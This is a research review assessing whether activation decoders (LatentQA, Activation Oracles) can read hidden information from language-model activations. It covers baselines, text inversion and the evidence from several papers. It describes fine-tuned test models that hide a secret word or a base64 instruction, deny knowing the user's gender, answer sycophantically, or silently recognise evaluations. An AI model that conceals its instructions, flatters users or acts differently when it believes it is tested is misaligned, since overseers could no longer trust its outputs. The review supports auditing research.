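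These results are weaker evidence that the third query is the best. It names two options, so random guessing would get 8 out of 16 on average and 11 or more about one time in ten. All 16 cases came from the "walk" group, so a decoder that preferred "walk" would do even better than guessing. The second query doesn't name any options, which makes its 7 correct answers at least as impressive as the third query's score. Asking the third query with its options in both orders, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* did with its own two options, and adding cases where the answer was "drive" would help to show whether the decoder was reading the activations or favoring one option.

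Some queries also require the auditor to know what there is to find. For their harder persona test, in which every persona was a scientist, Pan and colleagues replaced "What is the assistant's persona?" with "What is the assistant's most famous discovery?" The new query works well for telling scientists apart, but an auditor would have to know that the persona was a scientist before asking it. Similarly, an auditor would have to know that there was a secret word before asking "What is the secret word in this text?" By contrast, in their test on models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, Karvonen and colleagues used a single general query, "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", and did not try to improve it.

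Researchers can also choose activations and learning rates this way. For the Taboo test, supplying one activation instead of the whole sequence raised the accuracy of a decoder trained only on SPQA from 4.4% to 21.6%. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor without known answers may be unable to search for the best tokens. They also compared learning rates on four of their evaluations before choosing one. The full decoder was about equally good at most rates, so this can't have helped it much. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they used a cleaner method, picking the learning rate with training-like tests and with new tasks that do not appear in the paper's results.

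### Checking for guesses

The most direct check is a question-only baseline, which gives the decoder the question without the activations. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the question's wording or from answer patterns learned in training. Karvonen and colleagues do not report this baseline. Their untrained decoder can't replace it, because that decoder still receives the activations and hasn't learned answer patterns from the training set.

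A simple way to run the baseline is to leave the placeholder tokens empty. But the decoder was not trained on empty placeholders and may respond oddly, so this test could understate how well it can guess. A more demanding version trains a separate model on the same questions and answers without activations, to measure how much a model can learn from the questions alone.

Swapping activations between examples avoids the problem of empty placeholders, because every input still looks normal. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) ran this kind of check on a related method, which converted activations from DeepSeek V3 into lists of 50 tokens and had another language model infer the answer from each list. On 350 questions about a single fact, the first answer was correct 74.6% of the time. When each question got the list from a different example of the same task, accuracy fell to 0.6%, so almost none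 of the original accuracy came from guessing.

Yes/no questions need a more careful swap, because random swapping on a balanced test brings any decoder to about 50%, including one that never used the activations and was already at 50%. A more informative swap gives each question an activation for which the correct answer is the opposite. Suppose a decoder has 80% accuracy and makes errors equally often in both directions. After this swap, it should match the original answers only 20% of the time if it relies on the activations, while its answers will stay the same if it ignores them.

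Visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images, had the same problem earlier. (Pan and colleagues cite it as the inspiration for their own task.) Models could often do well by learning which answer usually goes with a type of question, without paying much attention to the image. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2018) introduced VQA-CP, which rearranged existing datasets so that the common answers to each type of question differed between training and test. A model that had learned to answer "tennis" to any question about a sport would lose points, and the accuracy of existing models dropped sharply. Activation decoders could be tested the same way, by training them on data where the answer to questions about place names is usually "Yes" and testing them on data where it is usually "No".

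These checks don't show whether a decoder that uses the activations was already trained on the same skill. On the historical-figures set, a decoder would pass all of them even if it had learned everything it needed from the gender dataset in training. The checks also don't detect text inversion, because reconstructing the target model's text requires its activations too.

### Splitting by template, property and task

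Researchers have to change what the decoder trains on to find out how much practised skills contribute to its accuracy. A template-disjoint split reserves some wordings for the test. If Claude writes 20 paraphrases of the tense question, the decoder might train on 15 and be tested on the other five. A drop in accuracy on those five would mean that the decoder depends on particular phrasings. High accuracy would be little evidence that it can answer new kinds of question, because it would already have trained on questions about tense.

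A property-disjoint split removes every training question about the tested property, whichever dataset it comes from. For the historical figures, this means dropping the gender dataset and any SPQA questions about a person's gender. For the headlines, it means dropping the named-entity questions. Karvonen and colleagues write in their blog post that they hope AOs can act as probes "on demand" for any property a researcher can describe, and this split best matches that hope.

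Training a decoder with and without the related dataset would measure the effect of the overlap. Suppose that accuracy on historical figures is 95% with the gender dataset in training and 90% without it (both numbers are invented). The decoder would then still do well on gender without being trained on that dataset. If accuracy fell to 55% instead, the original score would mostly reflect the gender dataset. The two training sets should be the same size, with extra examples from other tasks replacing the gender dataset, so that the comparison doesn't also measure the effect of having less data.

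Leaving out one task at a time extends this to the whole training mixture, and is practical for a small decoder. Training an AO on Qwen3-8B takes about 10 hours on one H100 GPU, so training seven decoders, each without one of the classification datasets, would take about 70 GPU-hours. Testing each one on its missing dataset would double the number of held-out classification sets from seven to fourteen. The same approach would take much more compute for Llama-3.3-70B, where training a single AO takes 90 hours on the newer H200.

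Context prediction is the hardest part of the training mixture to separate from the test, because its web pages and chats mention people of known gender, famous politicians and many news topics. Filtering can remove some properties. For example, removing all non-English text would give the decoder much less practice at recognising Dutch. But any useful text collection would probably still contain singular or plural subjects.

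## Can decoders answer kinds of question they were not trained on?

Decoders can answer some kinds of questions they were not trained on, but their accuracy varies widely. One decoder, trained on questions about instructions, personas and supplied facts, named a country's currency from activations 87% of the time but a star's constellation only 39%. Another did only a little better than chance at telling whether a model believed it was being evaluated.

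### Relational facts

Pan and colleagues tested their decoder on six relations between a subject and an object, such as a country and its currency. These properties were new to the decoder, but the form of the answer was fairly familiar, since more than half of the training data consisted of facts with questions about them. For each item, the target model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct) processed a short phrase from Wikipedia that mentioned the subject. The decoder received the activations from that phrase and a plain question, and could write up to 20 tokens.

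The two baselines were Patchscopes and linear probes. Patchscopes, an earlier method, inserts the activations into a copy of the model that has had no extra training and lets it complete a sentence like "The official currency of …". Unlike the decoder, the linear probes had training data for each relation. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Relation | Linear probe | Patchscopes | Trained decoder |
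|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| Food and country | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| Athlete and position | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Athlete and sport | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Product and company | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Star and constellation | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |

On average the decoder beat Patchscopes by 38.2 points and the probes by 32.2.

The decoder and Patchscopes start from the same model, with the same knowledge of countries and athletes. Training on other questions therefore accounts for most or all of the 38.2 points, which is real transfer. But that training may mainly have taught the decoder to use activations as input. An untrained copy has trouble with middle-layer vectors, which handicaps it on every question, including the kinds the decoder was trained on. Once training fixes this, the decoder can use the original model's knowledge of currencies.

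The table also can't show how much accuracy the decoder lost because the questions were new. That would require comparing it with a second decoder trained on these six relations. If the second decoder scored 90% on constellations, the first decoder's 39.2% would be low mostly because the questions were new. If it scored 45%, it would be more likely that the activations lacked the information, or that an 8-billion-parameter model can't identify many constellations.

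Patchscopes may also have done badly because of how the prompt was worded. In *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas*, Mansuri, Zachariah and Kojaku (2026) inserted averaged activations from scientific abstracts into an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B. When asked for the document's specific topic, the model output that the document was empty, but when given the opening "The following is a scientific abstract", it generated a continuation with some information about the topic. An untrained model's low score therefore depends partly on the prompt, and the apparent gain from training can depend on which prompt the baseline gets.

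The comparison with linear probes is weaker than the one with Patchscopes. Pan and colleagues copied the probe figures from the Patchscopes paper instead of training new probes, so some of the 32.2-point gap may come from differences between the two experiments. The probe's 5.1% accuracy on the food relation is also very low for a classifier trained on that relation, perhaps because it had too few examples for the number of possible countries. On athletes' positions, where there are fewer possible answers, the probe scored higher than the decoder, although the 99% confidence intervals just overlap.

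There is also some doubt about whether the released LatentQA decoder works. Mansuri and colleagues wanted to use it as a baseline for their own method, which turns each scientific paper into a small set of added weights that a language model can load and use to answer questions. They report that LatentQA "could not be reproduced from the released code and checkpoint". They give no scores for it because a broken baseline would have made their own method look good.

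The published files failed for another group on a different task, not in a repeat of the relation experiment, so this failure casts doubt on the files more than on the 38.2 points. Karvonen and colleagues have since trained working decoders on the same question-answer data with their own code, which is some reassurance about the data. But they did not rerun the six relations, so the relation results still come from a single group.

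### Yes/no classification as a new task

Karvonen and colleagues compared the decoder they trained on SPQA alone with an untrained copy and with the full AO on four models: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Claude Haiku 3.5. The SPQA-only decoder had never been trained on classification, so the seven held-out datasets tested it on a new form of answer and on mostly new properties.

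The untrained copies scored close to chance on all seven datasets. The full AOs, which were trained on yes/no questions, did better than the SPQA-only decoders. The AO for Claude Haiku 3.5 was somewhat weak at classification, which Karvonen and colleagues attributed to their choice of learning rate.

The SPQA-only decoder may score lower because it fails to extract the new properties from the activations, or it may extract them but have trouble answering "Yes" or "No" correctly. Karvonen and colleagues suspect something like the second problem in the untrained copies, whose near-chance scores they attribute to sensitivity to prompt format.

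Their results with Claude Haiku 3.5 on PersonaQA, the test about the tastes of invented people, also suggest that the form of the answer matters. On the open questions ("What is this person's favorite food?"), the differently trained decoders all scored about 35%, with differences within the margin of error. On the yes/no version, the full AO clearly beat the SPQA-only decoder. Both versions used the same target model and facts, so the SPQA-only decoder could apparently extract the information about as well as the full AO, but did worse when the answer had to take a form it was not trained on.

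When Karvonen and colleagues varied the learning rate for the Claude decoders, accuracy on yes/no and open-ended tests sometimes moved in opposite directions. A developer who tunes a decoder on yes/no questions, which are the easiest to score, could therefore make it worse at open-ended questions without noticing.

For this reason, the held-out classification scores are better evidence about new properties than about new tasks. The full AO had been trained on the question form and could apply it to new properties, such as the language of a text. The form was also new to the SPQA-only decoder, so its lower accuracy doesn't show how much of the information it had found.

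### User Gender

In the User Gender test, the target model has learned its user's gender from fine-tuning but denies knowing it. Karvonen and colleagues asked the decoder which gender the activations most likely referred to, and told it to answer only "Male" or "Female".

This question is close to one the full AO was trained on, and only the form of the answer differs. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, the AO answered correctly 97% of the time with activations from the whole prompt and 99.5% with those from only the last ten tokens.

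The SPQA-only decoder was not trained on a gender dataset. SPQA does contain personas, many of whom presumably have a gender, but those belong to the assistant and the test is about the user. The query also specifies the form of the answer, and any chat model can follow that kind of instruction. The question was therefore new to this decoder, but not radically different from its training. At its best learning rate the decoder scored 91%, so direct training on questions about gender is evidently not necessary for a high score.

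That 91% was the best result out of six learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.0003. The second best gave 65%, so the remaining four gave 65% or less. The test has two possible answers, and a decoder that guesses will be right about half the time. With the formula for guessing introduced earlier, r = (A − b) / (1 − b), and b = 0.5:

- an accuracy of 91% corresponds to reading the gender in 82% of cases
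- an accuracy of 65% corresponds to reading it in 30% of cases

Changing one training setting reduced the decoder's apparent ability by more than half, even though the data, the query and the target models stayed the same. The full AO was much more stable across learning rates on the same model, except at the highest rate, where training went badly.

One possible explanation is that the learning rate changed which answer the decoder is biased towards. Each target model has a user of a single gender, so the bias affects every query about that model in the same way. If half of the test queries are about male users, a decoder that is right about all of the male users and 30% of the female users will score 65%. It might still give "Female" a higher probability for female users than for male users. A measure that compares probabilities across cases would detect this, but accuracy wouldn't distinguish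 this decoder from one that reads gender poorly in both groups.

The full training mixture seems to have improved reliability more than peak performance. It raised the best score by only about 6 points over SPQA alone, but it made a good score depend much less on the choice of settings. The gain in reliability may come from the gender dataset or from the 15-fold increase in training data, since the comparison changed both at once.

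### Secret Side Constraint

This test uses a fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B that follows a base64-encoded instruction without revealing it. Base64 is a way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. The decoder has to state the instruction's exact wording.

The question closely resembles those in SPQA, many of which ask what instruction the assistant was given. In some of the training examples, the decoder receives only activations from the later conversation. The new parts are the requirement for exact words, the encoding and the fine-tuned target. SPQA answers are descriptions, and the decoder still gave descriptions here. One sample reply in the paper describes the constraint only as "a statement in English", which may be true but gives no information about the secret.

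The full AO scored 59%. The best earlier white-box method (one that looks inside the model) scored 52%, and was based on the logit lens, which maps an activation directly to the vocabulary token with the highest score. The SPQA-only decoder was within the standard error of that 52%, so training on SPQA alone was enough to achieve most of the full AO's performance. This fits with the question's similarity to SPQA.

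A lead of 7 points is modest. If the two methods had been tested on separate, independent items, it would take about 385 items for each method before a gap of this size reached the usual 95% significance level:

n = 1.96² · (0.59 · 0.41 + 0.52 · 0.48) / 0.07² ≈ 385

Fewer items would be enough if both methods ran on the same items and the analysis compared their results on each one. Design choices can matter as much as the choice of method. When Karvonen and colleagues inserted the activations after the decoder's second layer instead of its first, the score on this test rose by 11%, which is larger than the decoder's lead over the logit lens.

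The choice of layer in the target model had a similar effect. On the classification sets, the AO's accuracy was about the same at all three depths it had trained on. On Secret Side Constraint, User Gender and Taboo (the secret-word test), it did worse at 75% depth than at 50%. The decoder had trained on both depths equally, so depth alone doesn't explain the difference. The secrets may be easier to find in the middle layers, or a decoder may be more sensitive to the choice of layer when several things about a task are new at once.

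### Sycophancy and the dispute over accuracy

Sycophancy was not among the AO's seven classification tasks. Two groups tested the AO for sycophancy detection with yes/no questions, a format it was trained on, and got quite different results.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda started from about 200 prompts built on Scruples, a dataset of everyday moral disputes, where Qwen3-32B reliably switched its answer when the prompt hinted at the user's preference. They tested ten prompts with the hint and ten without. The model's written reasoning defended the preferred answer without mentioning the user's preference, so the text didn't reveal the user's influence. They asked the released AO about that influence at many positions in the reasoning.

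Most positions gave little signal. The AO reached an AUC of 0.60 with activations from the model's whole reply. It reached 0.55 when asked which of the two answers the model was about to give, using activations from the tokens just before the reply.

Bauer and colleagues reran a sycophancy test, also based on Scruples, for their evaluation suite. On this test, the original AO had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83. They conclude that the near-chance results from Jakkli and colleagues are largely a calibration artefact of the AO's tendency to answer "No".

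An invented example shows how accuracy and AUC can differ like this. Let s be the decoder's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". The decoder answers "Yes" only when s is above zero.

| Cases | Values of s |
|---|---|
| Four sycophantic replies | −0.5, −1.0, −1.5, −3.0 |
| Four other replies | −2.0, −2.5, −3.5, −4.0 |

Every value is negative, so the decoder says "No" all eight times and gets an accuracy of 50%. But in 14 of the 16 possible pairs of a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic reply, the sycophantic one has the higher value, which gives an AUC of 14/16, or about 0.88. The decoder distinguishes the two kinds of reply quite well, but its cut-off is in the wrong place.

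This explains the gap between 0.50 and 0.83 in Bauer and colleagues' own test. It doesn't obviously explain the result from Jakkli and colleagues, because their 0.60 was already an AUC. Moving every value of s up or down by the same amount leaves an AUC unchanged, so a constant preference for "No" can't have lowered it. The exception would be an AUC that someone calculates from the final answers alone. With only two possible scores, it reduces to

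AUC = (share of sycophantic cases answered "Yes" + share of other cases answered "No") / 2

and a decoder that always says "No" then gets exactly 0.5. If Jakkli and colleagues ranked their cases by final answers, calibration could account for much of the difference. If they ranked them by the decoder's probabilities, it can't.

The small sample is a simpler explanation. If each of the 20 prompts counts as one case, the standard error of the AUC is about 0.13 by the usual approximation, and the 95% interval around 0.60 runs from about 0.35 to 0.85. That range includes both chance and the 0.83 from Bauer and colleagues, so the two results might not conflict.

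Jakkli and colleagues also studied a larger target model, with 32 billion parameters, while Bauer and colleagues did much of their work on Qwen3-8B. Bauer and colleagues recommend giving the decoder activations from at least 20 tokens, and many of the positions that Jakkli and colleagues tried covered far fewer. To settle the matter, someone would have to run both groups' questions on one larger set of prompts with the same target model and report AUC from the decoder's probabilities.

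Jakkli and colleagues trained a linear probe on the same activations and got an AUC of 0.77. They point out that they scored it on its training data, so the figure is probably too high. The model also answered A without the hint and B with it, so the probe could separate the two groups by recognising the answer, without detecting any influence from the user. The 0.77 is therefore not a fair target for the AO, which had no information linking B to sycophancy.

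Even if 0.83 is right, an auditor can't rely on the AO's plain answer to "Is this sycophantic?", which was right only half the time in that test. The auditor has to use the AO's probabilities instead, and either find a good cut-off, which takes labelled examples of sycophancy, or rank many replies and inspect the ones at the top. Ranking needs no labels and is a reasonable way to use a decoder on a new property, but it requires a batch of cases to compare and can't establish whether a single reply is sycophantic.

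### Questions about what a model believes

Some questions that matter for oversight concern the target model's own view of its situation. Karvonen and colleagues informally tried one. They had Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her*, found three errors in the fourteen details it gave, and asked the AO at various points in the description, "Are you confident that the statement in this text is accurate?"

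The AO flagged three of the fourteen details, and caught two of the errors. Flagging three at random would catch at least two of the errors about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence at best. The AO had also trained on questions about whether statements are true, so the question was only partly new. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its own claims worked about equally well, and the researchers did not pursue the experiment further.

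*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* contains a much more thorough test. It concerns models that recognise an evaluation without saying so. Such tests are usually difficult because nobody knows whether the model recognised a given prompt as an evaluation. To solve this, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its final answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, and to leave the subject out of its written reasoning. They then used the sign to label whether the model had recognised an evaluation. They trained the AO on the base model, so it could not have learned what the sign meant.

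The researchers asked the AO whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. For each prompt, they took activations from before the sign appeared and measured how well the AO's preference for "evaluation" over "deployment" predicted whether the sign would follow. They tried 18 versions of the measurement, varying the layer, the order of the two options and whether a prefix forced the AO to choose one. They also tried 11 positions in the text.

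The best version had a median AUC of 0.632 over four sets of prompts. It used activations from three quarters of the way through the model, just before the model's reply begins. The table compares it with the same measurement on the untrained copy and with the best versions of a linear probe and the Jacobian Lens at the same position. The Jacobian Lens estimates which words an activation will make more likely later on, and here it compares words about evaluation with words about deployment.

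| Prompts | AO | Untrained copy, same query | Best linear probe | Best Jacobian Lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.562 | 0.431 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.716 | 0.196 | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.702 | 0.294 | 0.512 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.632 | 0.362 | 0.661 | 0.717 |

The paper concludes that none of these methods reliably detects the model's awareness, and that the AO shows "little to no ability" to do so. The 0.632 is also biased upward, because the researchers picked the best version after seeing all the scores.

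The BBH results deserve little weight for any method. Every BBH prompt in this set begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the section sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a method could score well just by detecting the type of problem. Without BBH, the medians for the same measurements are 0.56 for the AO, 0.53 for the probe and 0.66 for the Jacobian Lens.

Most of the AO's large improvement over the untrained copy in the table is a change in the direction of the scores. The untrained copy's AUC of 0.196 on BBH means that it usually gave the higher "evaluation" score to the wrong case. Reversing its answers would give 0.804 on BBH and 0.706 on EvalAwareBench, at least as good as the AO on both. Training was still useful because an auditor without labels wouldn't know to reverse the answers, but it doesn't seem to have brought out much more information. The paper reaches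 a similar conclusion from a different comparison, in which the untrained copy reaches a median of 0.580 with a free choice among the 18 versions.

The AO scored low on WildChat, even though the probe and the Jacobian Lens both reached about 0.8 from the same token. The Jacobian Lens used a range of layers that includes the one the AO read. The activations therefore contained information that predicted the section sign fairly well, so missing information can't fully explain the AO's low score. On Triggers, all of the methods were close to chance, so the information may have been missing there. The Triggers estimates are also imprecise, because the model produced the sign on only about 5% of those prompts.

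Some of the AO's errors may come from the label. The section sign mostly follows cues that a prompt is a test question, such as a multiple-choice format. On the paper's safety benchmarks, the base model often writes about the intent behind a request (for example, that someone may be probing how it handles harmful requests), but the trained model seldom produces the sign there. The sign's correlation with the base model's remarks was 0.42 for remarks about test-question cues and −0.09 for remarks about intent. If the AO read from the activations that the user was probing the model, "evaluation" would be a sensible answer to the query as worded, but the test would often count it as wrong.

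## Was the answer read from the activations?

A decoder can answer a new question correctly without getting any information about the target model beyond the text that model processed. It can reconstruct that text from the activations and answer from the reconstruction, which is called text inversion, or it can rely on what it has already learned as a language model. Such answers are of little use to an auditor, who usually has the text and could ask an ordinary chat model the same question.

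### Two ways around the internal state

Decoders often combine text inversion with their own knowledge. A decoder that recovers only the word "Italy" can answer that the country's currency is the euro, and it will be right even if the target model was not representing the euro or could not name Italy's currency.

If T is the text and θ stands for the target model's weights, the activations are

V = f_θ(T)

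The text and the weights fully determine the activations, so anything in V that isn't in T must come from θ. A decoder with weights φ that relies on inversion instead computes

answer = g_φ(T̂, q)

where T̂ is its reconstruction of the text and q is the query. The target's own knowledge plays no part in this. But the decoder started as a copy of the target, so φ and θ contain nearly the same facts, and both routes usually lead to the same answer.

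A test has to break that match. Researchers have done this by fine-tuning the target model on facts the decoder lacks, by changing the context while keeping the words at the supplied positions fixed, and by directly adding a vector to the activations.

Text inversion also suggests a sceptical explanation, that decoders may answer new questions by reconstructing the text and answering from it. Chat models can answer almost any question about a text they are given, so a decoder that worked this way could do the same, but it would fail on questions about internal state that the text doesn't reveal. There is strong evidence that decoders can answer new questions about the text, at least when they get activations for all of it. The prediction that they fail on unstated internal state is too sweeping, because they do recover some of it.

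### What a text-only model can do

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues call information privileged if it is accessible from a model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2026, first circulated in 2025). They asked whether the six relations that Pan and colleagues used, such as country and currency, require such information.

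They trained a decoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Pan and colleagues' data and code. As a text-only baseline, they gave the same model the original phrase and the question, without activations. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 15 layers for the decoder.

| Relation | Items | Decoder | Text-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 128 | 79 | 82 |
| Food and country | 36 | 45 | 58 |
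| Athlete and position | 1,344 | 66 | 59 |
| Athlete and sport | 1,088 | 84 | 76 |
| Product and company | 864 | 67 | 67 |
| Star and constellation | 176 | 41 | 43 |
| Average | | 64 | 64 |

On a second model, Ministral-8B, the text-only baseline was ahead by 68% to 61%.

The experiment is also an independent repeat of the relation test, so the relation results don't come from only one group. The decoder averaged 64%, compared with 70% for Pan and colleagues' original, and the code ran with minimal changes.

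The baseline also helps to explain why accuracy varied so much between relations. The decoder got 41% of the constellation questions right, but the same model got only 43% right when it could read the phrase, so the decoder did about as well as its knowledge of stars allows. Across the six relations, decoder accuracy and baseline accuracy have a correlation of about 0.9. Most of the variation seems to come from what an 8-billion-parameter model knows, and little from how unfamiliar the question was.

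The decoder did better than the baseline on both questions about athletes, by statistically significant margins. Perhaps the target model had already retrieved the athlete's sport while processing the name, which would make the sport easier to read. The scoring may also have favoured the decoder, since it counted only the first 20 tokens of an answer and chat models tend to be wordy. On Ministral, the text-only baseline did better than the decoder on sports.

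When the decoder ties with the text-only baseline, the test can't show whether the decoder got anything more than the phrase from the activations. It must still have got the country or the athlete from them, because it wasn't given the phrase.

### Reconstructing the text

Li and colleagues then checked whether activations contain enough of the text for inversion to work. They trained a separate copy of Llama on 8.8 million web passages to reproduce a text from its layer-15 activations, and scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences from 0 to 100. With activations for every token, the reconstructions of the relation phrases scored 95. From a single activation, Llama scored 6 and T5-Base, an older type of model, scored 13.

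An ordinary Llama then answered the six relational questions using the reconstructed phrases. It averaged 64%, the same as the trained decoder, when the phrases were reconstructed from all the activations, and about 30% when T5-Base reconstructed them from a single activation.

This shows that text inversion could account for the decoder's score, but not that the decoder works this way. The reconstructing model was trained to reconstruct text, whereas Pan and colleagues' data contains no examples of reproducing arbitrary text. The case for text inversion is stronger with Activation Oracles (AOs), because 60% of their training examples require them to produce nearby tokens.

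Supplying only one activation limits inversion but doesn't prevent it. From one activation of the phrase "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005", T5-Base produced "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". The reconstruction names the wrong stadium, but it's enough to tell that the text is in English and probably about sport. Karvonen and colleagues favoured single activations in classification training because a full sequence makes many of those tasks solvable by inversion. However, several of their held-out questions concern broad properties, such as language or topic, that could be identified even from a poor reconstruction.

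### Facts that only the target model has learned

To test for privileged information, Li and colleagues built PersonaQA, a dataset about 72 invented people. Each has a country and five favourites: a food, a drink, a music genre, a sport and a board game. The researchers fine-tuned a target model on 250 biographies and 250 interviews per person. They then gave it the prompt "My name is Mohammad Aziz" and asked the decoder about his attributes. The prompt contains only the name, so even a perfect reconstruction of it would contain none of those attributes.

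They made three versions of the dataset. The table gives average accuracy over the six attributes, in percent, for Llama.

| Version | Example of what the target learned | Text-only baseline | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket | 15.2 | 32.7 |
| Shuffled | Mohammad Aziz is from France and likes skiing | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Fantasy | Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and likes Zephyrball | 0 | 0 |

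In the original version, the attributes fit the names, so a model can guess many attributes from the names. Without this pattern, the decoder's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

Li and colleagues also scored the decoder's answers about the shuffled model against the original, unshuffled facts. For countries, accuracy rose from 3% to 94%. The decoder usually gave the country the name suggests, although the target model had learned a different one. They take this as evidence that the decoder was answering from its own knowledge.

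The target model also had ordinary training before it learned the invented facts, and its activations for "Mohammad Aziz" may well still contain an association with Pakistan. Another possibility, then, is that the decoder correctly read that association from the activations but missed the invented fact being tested.

The Fantasy version avoids this problem because no model has prior associations with invented people such as Gravos Brixuna. The fine-tuned target completed sentences about these people with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute, while the decoder got nothing right. However, the decoder had to produce names it had never encountered, such as "Zephyrball", which is considerably harder than picking out a familiar word.

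In a further experiment, the researchers taught the decoder about the fantasy world as well. They expanded the dataset to 200 people and limited each attribute to ten values. The decoder now averaged 24% on people it had not learned about. When they paired a decoder that knew the fantasy world with an ordinary Llama that had never learned any of it, the decoder averaged 27%.

None of those correct answers can have come from the target model's knowledge. The decoder may have recovered the name and recalled the facts about that person, as Li and colleagues suggest, or it may have guessed from a short list of familiar values. Guessing among ten equally common values would be right 10% of the time, and uneven frequencies would raise that rate. The two tests used different people, so the 24% and 27% aren't directly comparable. Still, the 24% is weak evidence that the decoder read the answers from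 the activations, because a decoder can do about as well on a target that lacks the relevant knowledge.

A decoder from a different model family would share less of the target's knowledge, which might make this kind of confusion easier to detect. Li and colleagues tried this on the six relations by training Ministral to read Llama's activations. It scored 20% on sports and 8% or less on each of the other relations, too low to be useful as a control.

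### The Activation Oracle reply

Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test on AOs. The original PersonaQA data wasn't public, so they built their own version with guidance from its creators. It has 100 invented people, 500 texts about each, and shuffled attributes. They fine-tuned target models on it and used the same prompt, "My name is" followed by a name. The AOs had trained only on the original models, so they hadn't seen the new facts in training.

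The full AO reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5 and about 14% on the open models, where an untrained decoder got about 5%. Text inversion can't explain the gain on the open models, because the prompt reveals only the name and shuffling makes the name uninformative. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because with 600 facts the standard error of a 14% score is about 1.4 percentage points if the answers are independent. Part of the gain could come from the decoder learning which answers are common or how to answer briefly, but some of it probably reflects facts that the target model learned in fine-tuning.

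The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues' decoder was trained only on Pan and colleagues' data (SPQA), and it scored close to zero on shuffled facts. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a decoder trained only on SPQA did poorly on Qwen3-8B, and that performance improved greatly when they added the other training tasks.

It's hard to say whether 14% is a poor result, because nobody knows how much information was available to read. There are three rough guides:

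- The target models answered open questions about the invented people with over 80% accuracy.
- They got only about 55% on yes/no versions of the questions, where guessing gives 50%.
- Linear probes averaged 25% in Li and colleagues' extended Fantasy dataset.

The 80% shows that the facts are in the target's weights, but not that they are in the activations for "My name is Ahmed Hassan". A model could store someone's favourite food and retrieve it only when a question requires it. The decoder can't retrieve it itself, because it lacks the fine-tuned weights. The 55% adds to this concern because it suggests that the target models can use the facts only in some contexts. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the facts may not be robustly encoded in the activations.

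The 25% isn't a true ceiling either, because a better probe might have found more. It also comes from a different dataset and target model, with probes trained on 160 people and tested on 40. Testing on 40 people gives a standard error of about 7 points for a single attribute. Karvonen and colleagues' own dataset has too few people per answer to train probes.

One test would be to take activations from the end of a prompt such as "Ahmed Hassan's favourite food is", just before the target model gives the right answer, when it should have already retrieved the fact. If the decoder did much better on these activations, its low score on the bare name would mostly be due to information missing from the name's activations.

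The AO's 97% on the User Gender test is a clearer success, because the answer can't be found in the prompt or inferred from general knowledge. A decoder can therefore recover information that is absent from the text, at least when the answer is one of two familiar words and fine-tuning has made that answer relevant to all of the target model's output.

### The same words in a different context

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli et al.) looked for unstated internal state in Qwen3-32B, using the model's released AO. Nobody had fine-tuned Qwen3-32B for this purpose.

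The researchers wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an incomplete version. In one pair, the complete version gives a swimming pool's length and width, and the incomplete version gives only its floor area. The model's reasoning on incomplete problems was visibly confused. The researchers picked 54 passages from the model's reasoning that don't reveal which version it was working on, such as "That means we only need to". They then asked the AO whether the model was missing information.

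| Problem | Passage | AO reports missing information |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The model's own words | 59% |
| Incomplete | The model's own words | 78% |
| Incomplete | Words copied from the complete case | 57% |

The first and third rows are the informative ones to compare because the words are identical but the model's situation differs. The AO's classification was the same in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified what was missing (according to the post's summary, it did so once), and for complete problems it reported a nonexistent gap more than half the time.

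We would expect this from a decoder that reconstructs the nearby words and answers from them. The higher rate in the second row might come from differences in the passages' wording.

The result has two other possible explanations. The activations for a few bland words may contain little information about a gap in the problem statement, in which case no decoder could have found it. A linear probe trained to separate the first and third conditions would help settle this. The AO's probability of answering "yes" could also have shifted without changing its final answer. Bauer and colleagues found that this could happen with yes/no questions about sycophancy. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers would detect such a shift. The sample is also small, since the 54 passages come from only 25 pairs of problems.

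In another test, Jakkli and colleagues gave the model arithmetic problems to answer without any written reasoning. They gave the AO activations from before the answer and asked what number was coming. It repeatedly answered "the number 10" or "value of 12", whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369. The model may not have computed −8369 before it began to write, which makes the longer problems a hard test for the AO. But the AO also failed on 1 + 1. The researchers note that the right number might have ranked high among the AO's alternative answers, but they didn't check.

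### Editing the earlier reasoning

In a related experiment, Jakkli and colleagues began with cases where the AO had correctly said why the model was about to reconsider its answer. They then introduced a different mistake earlier in the reasoning, but kept the words at the positions supplied to the AO the same. If the AO reads the model's state, its explanation should change.

In one example, the model uses an algebraic identity to check that 17 × 23 = 391, and the AO answers that the model is exploring algebraic identities. In the edited version, the model checks only the last digit. The AO receives activations from the same few characters in both versions (a full stop and the word "Wait"), but for the edited version it answers that the model is uncertain about the result "beyond the last digit".

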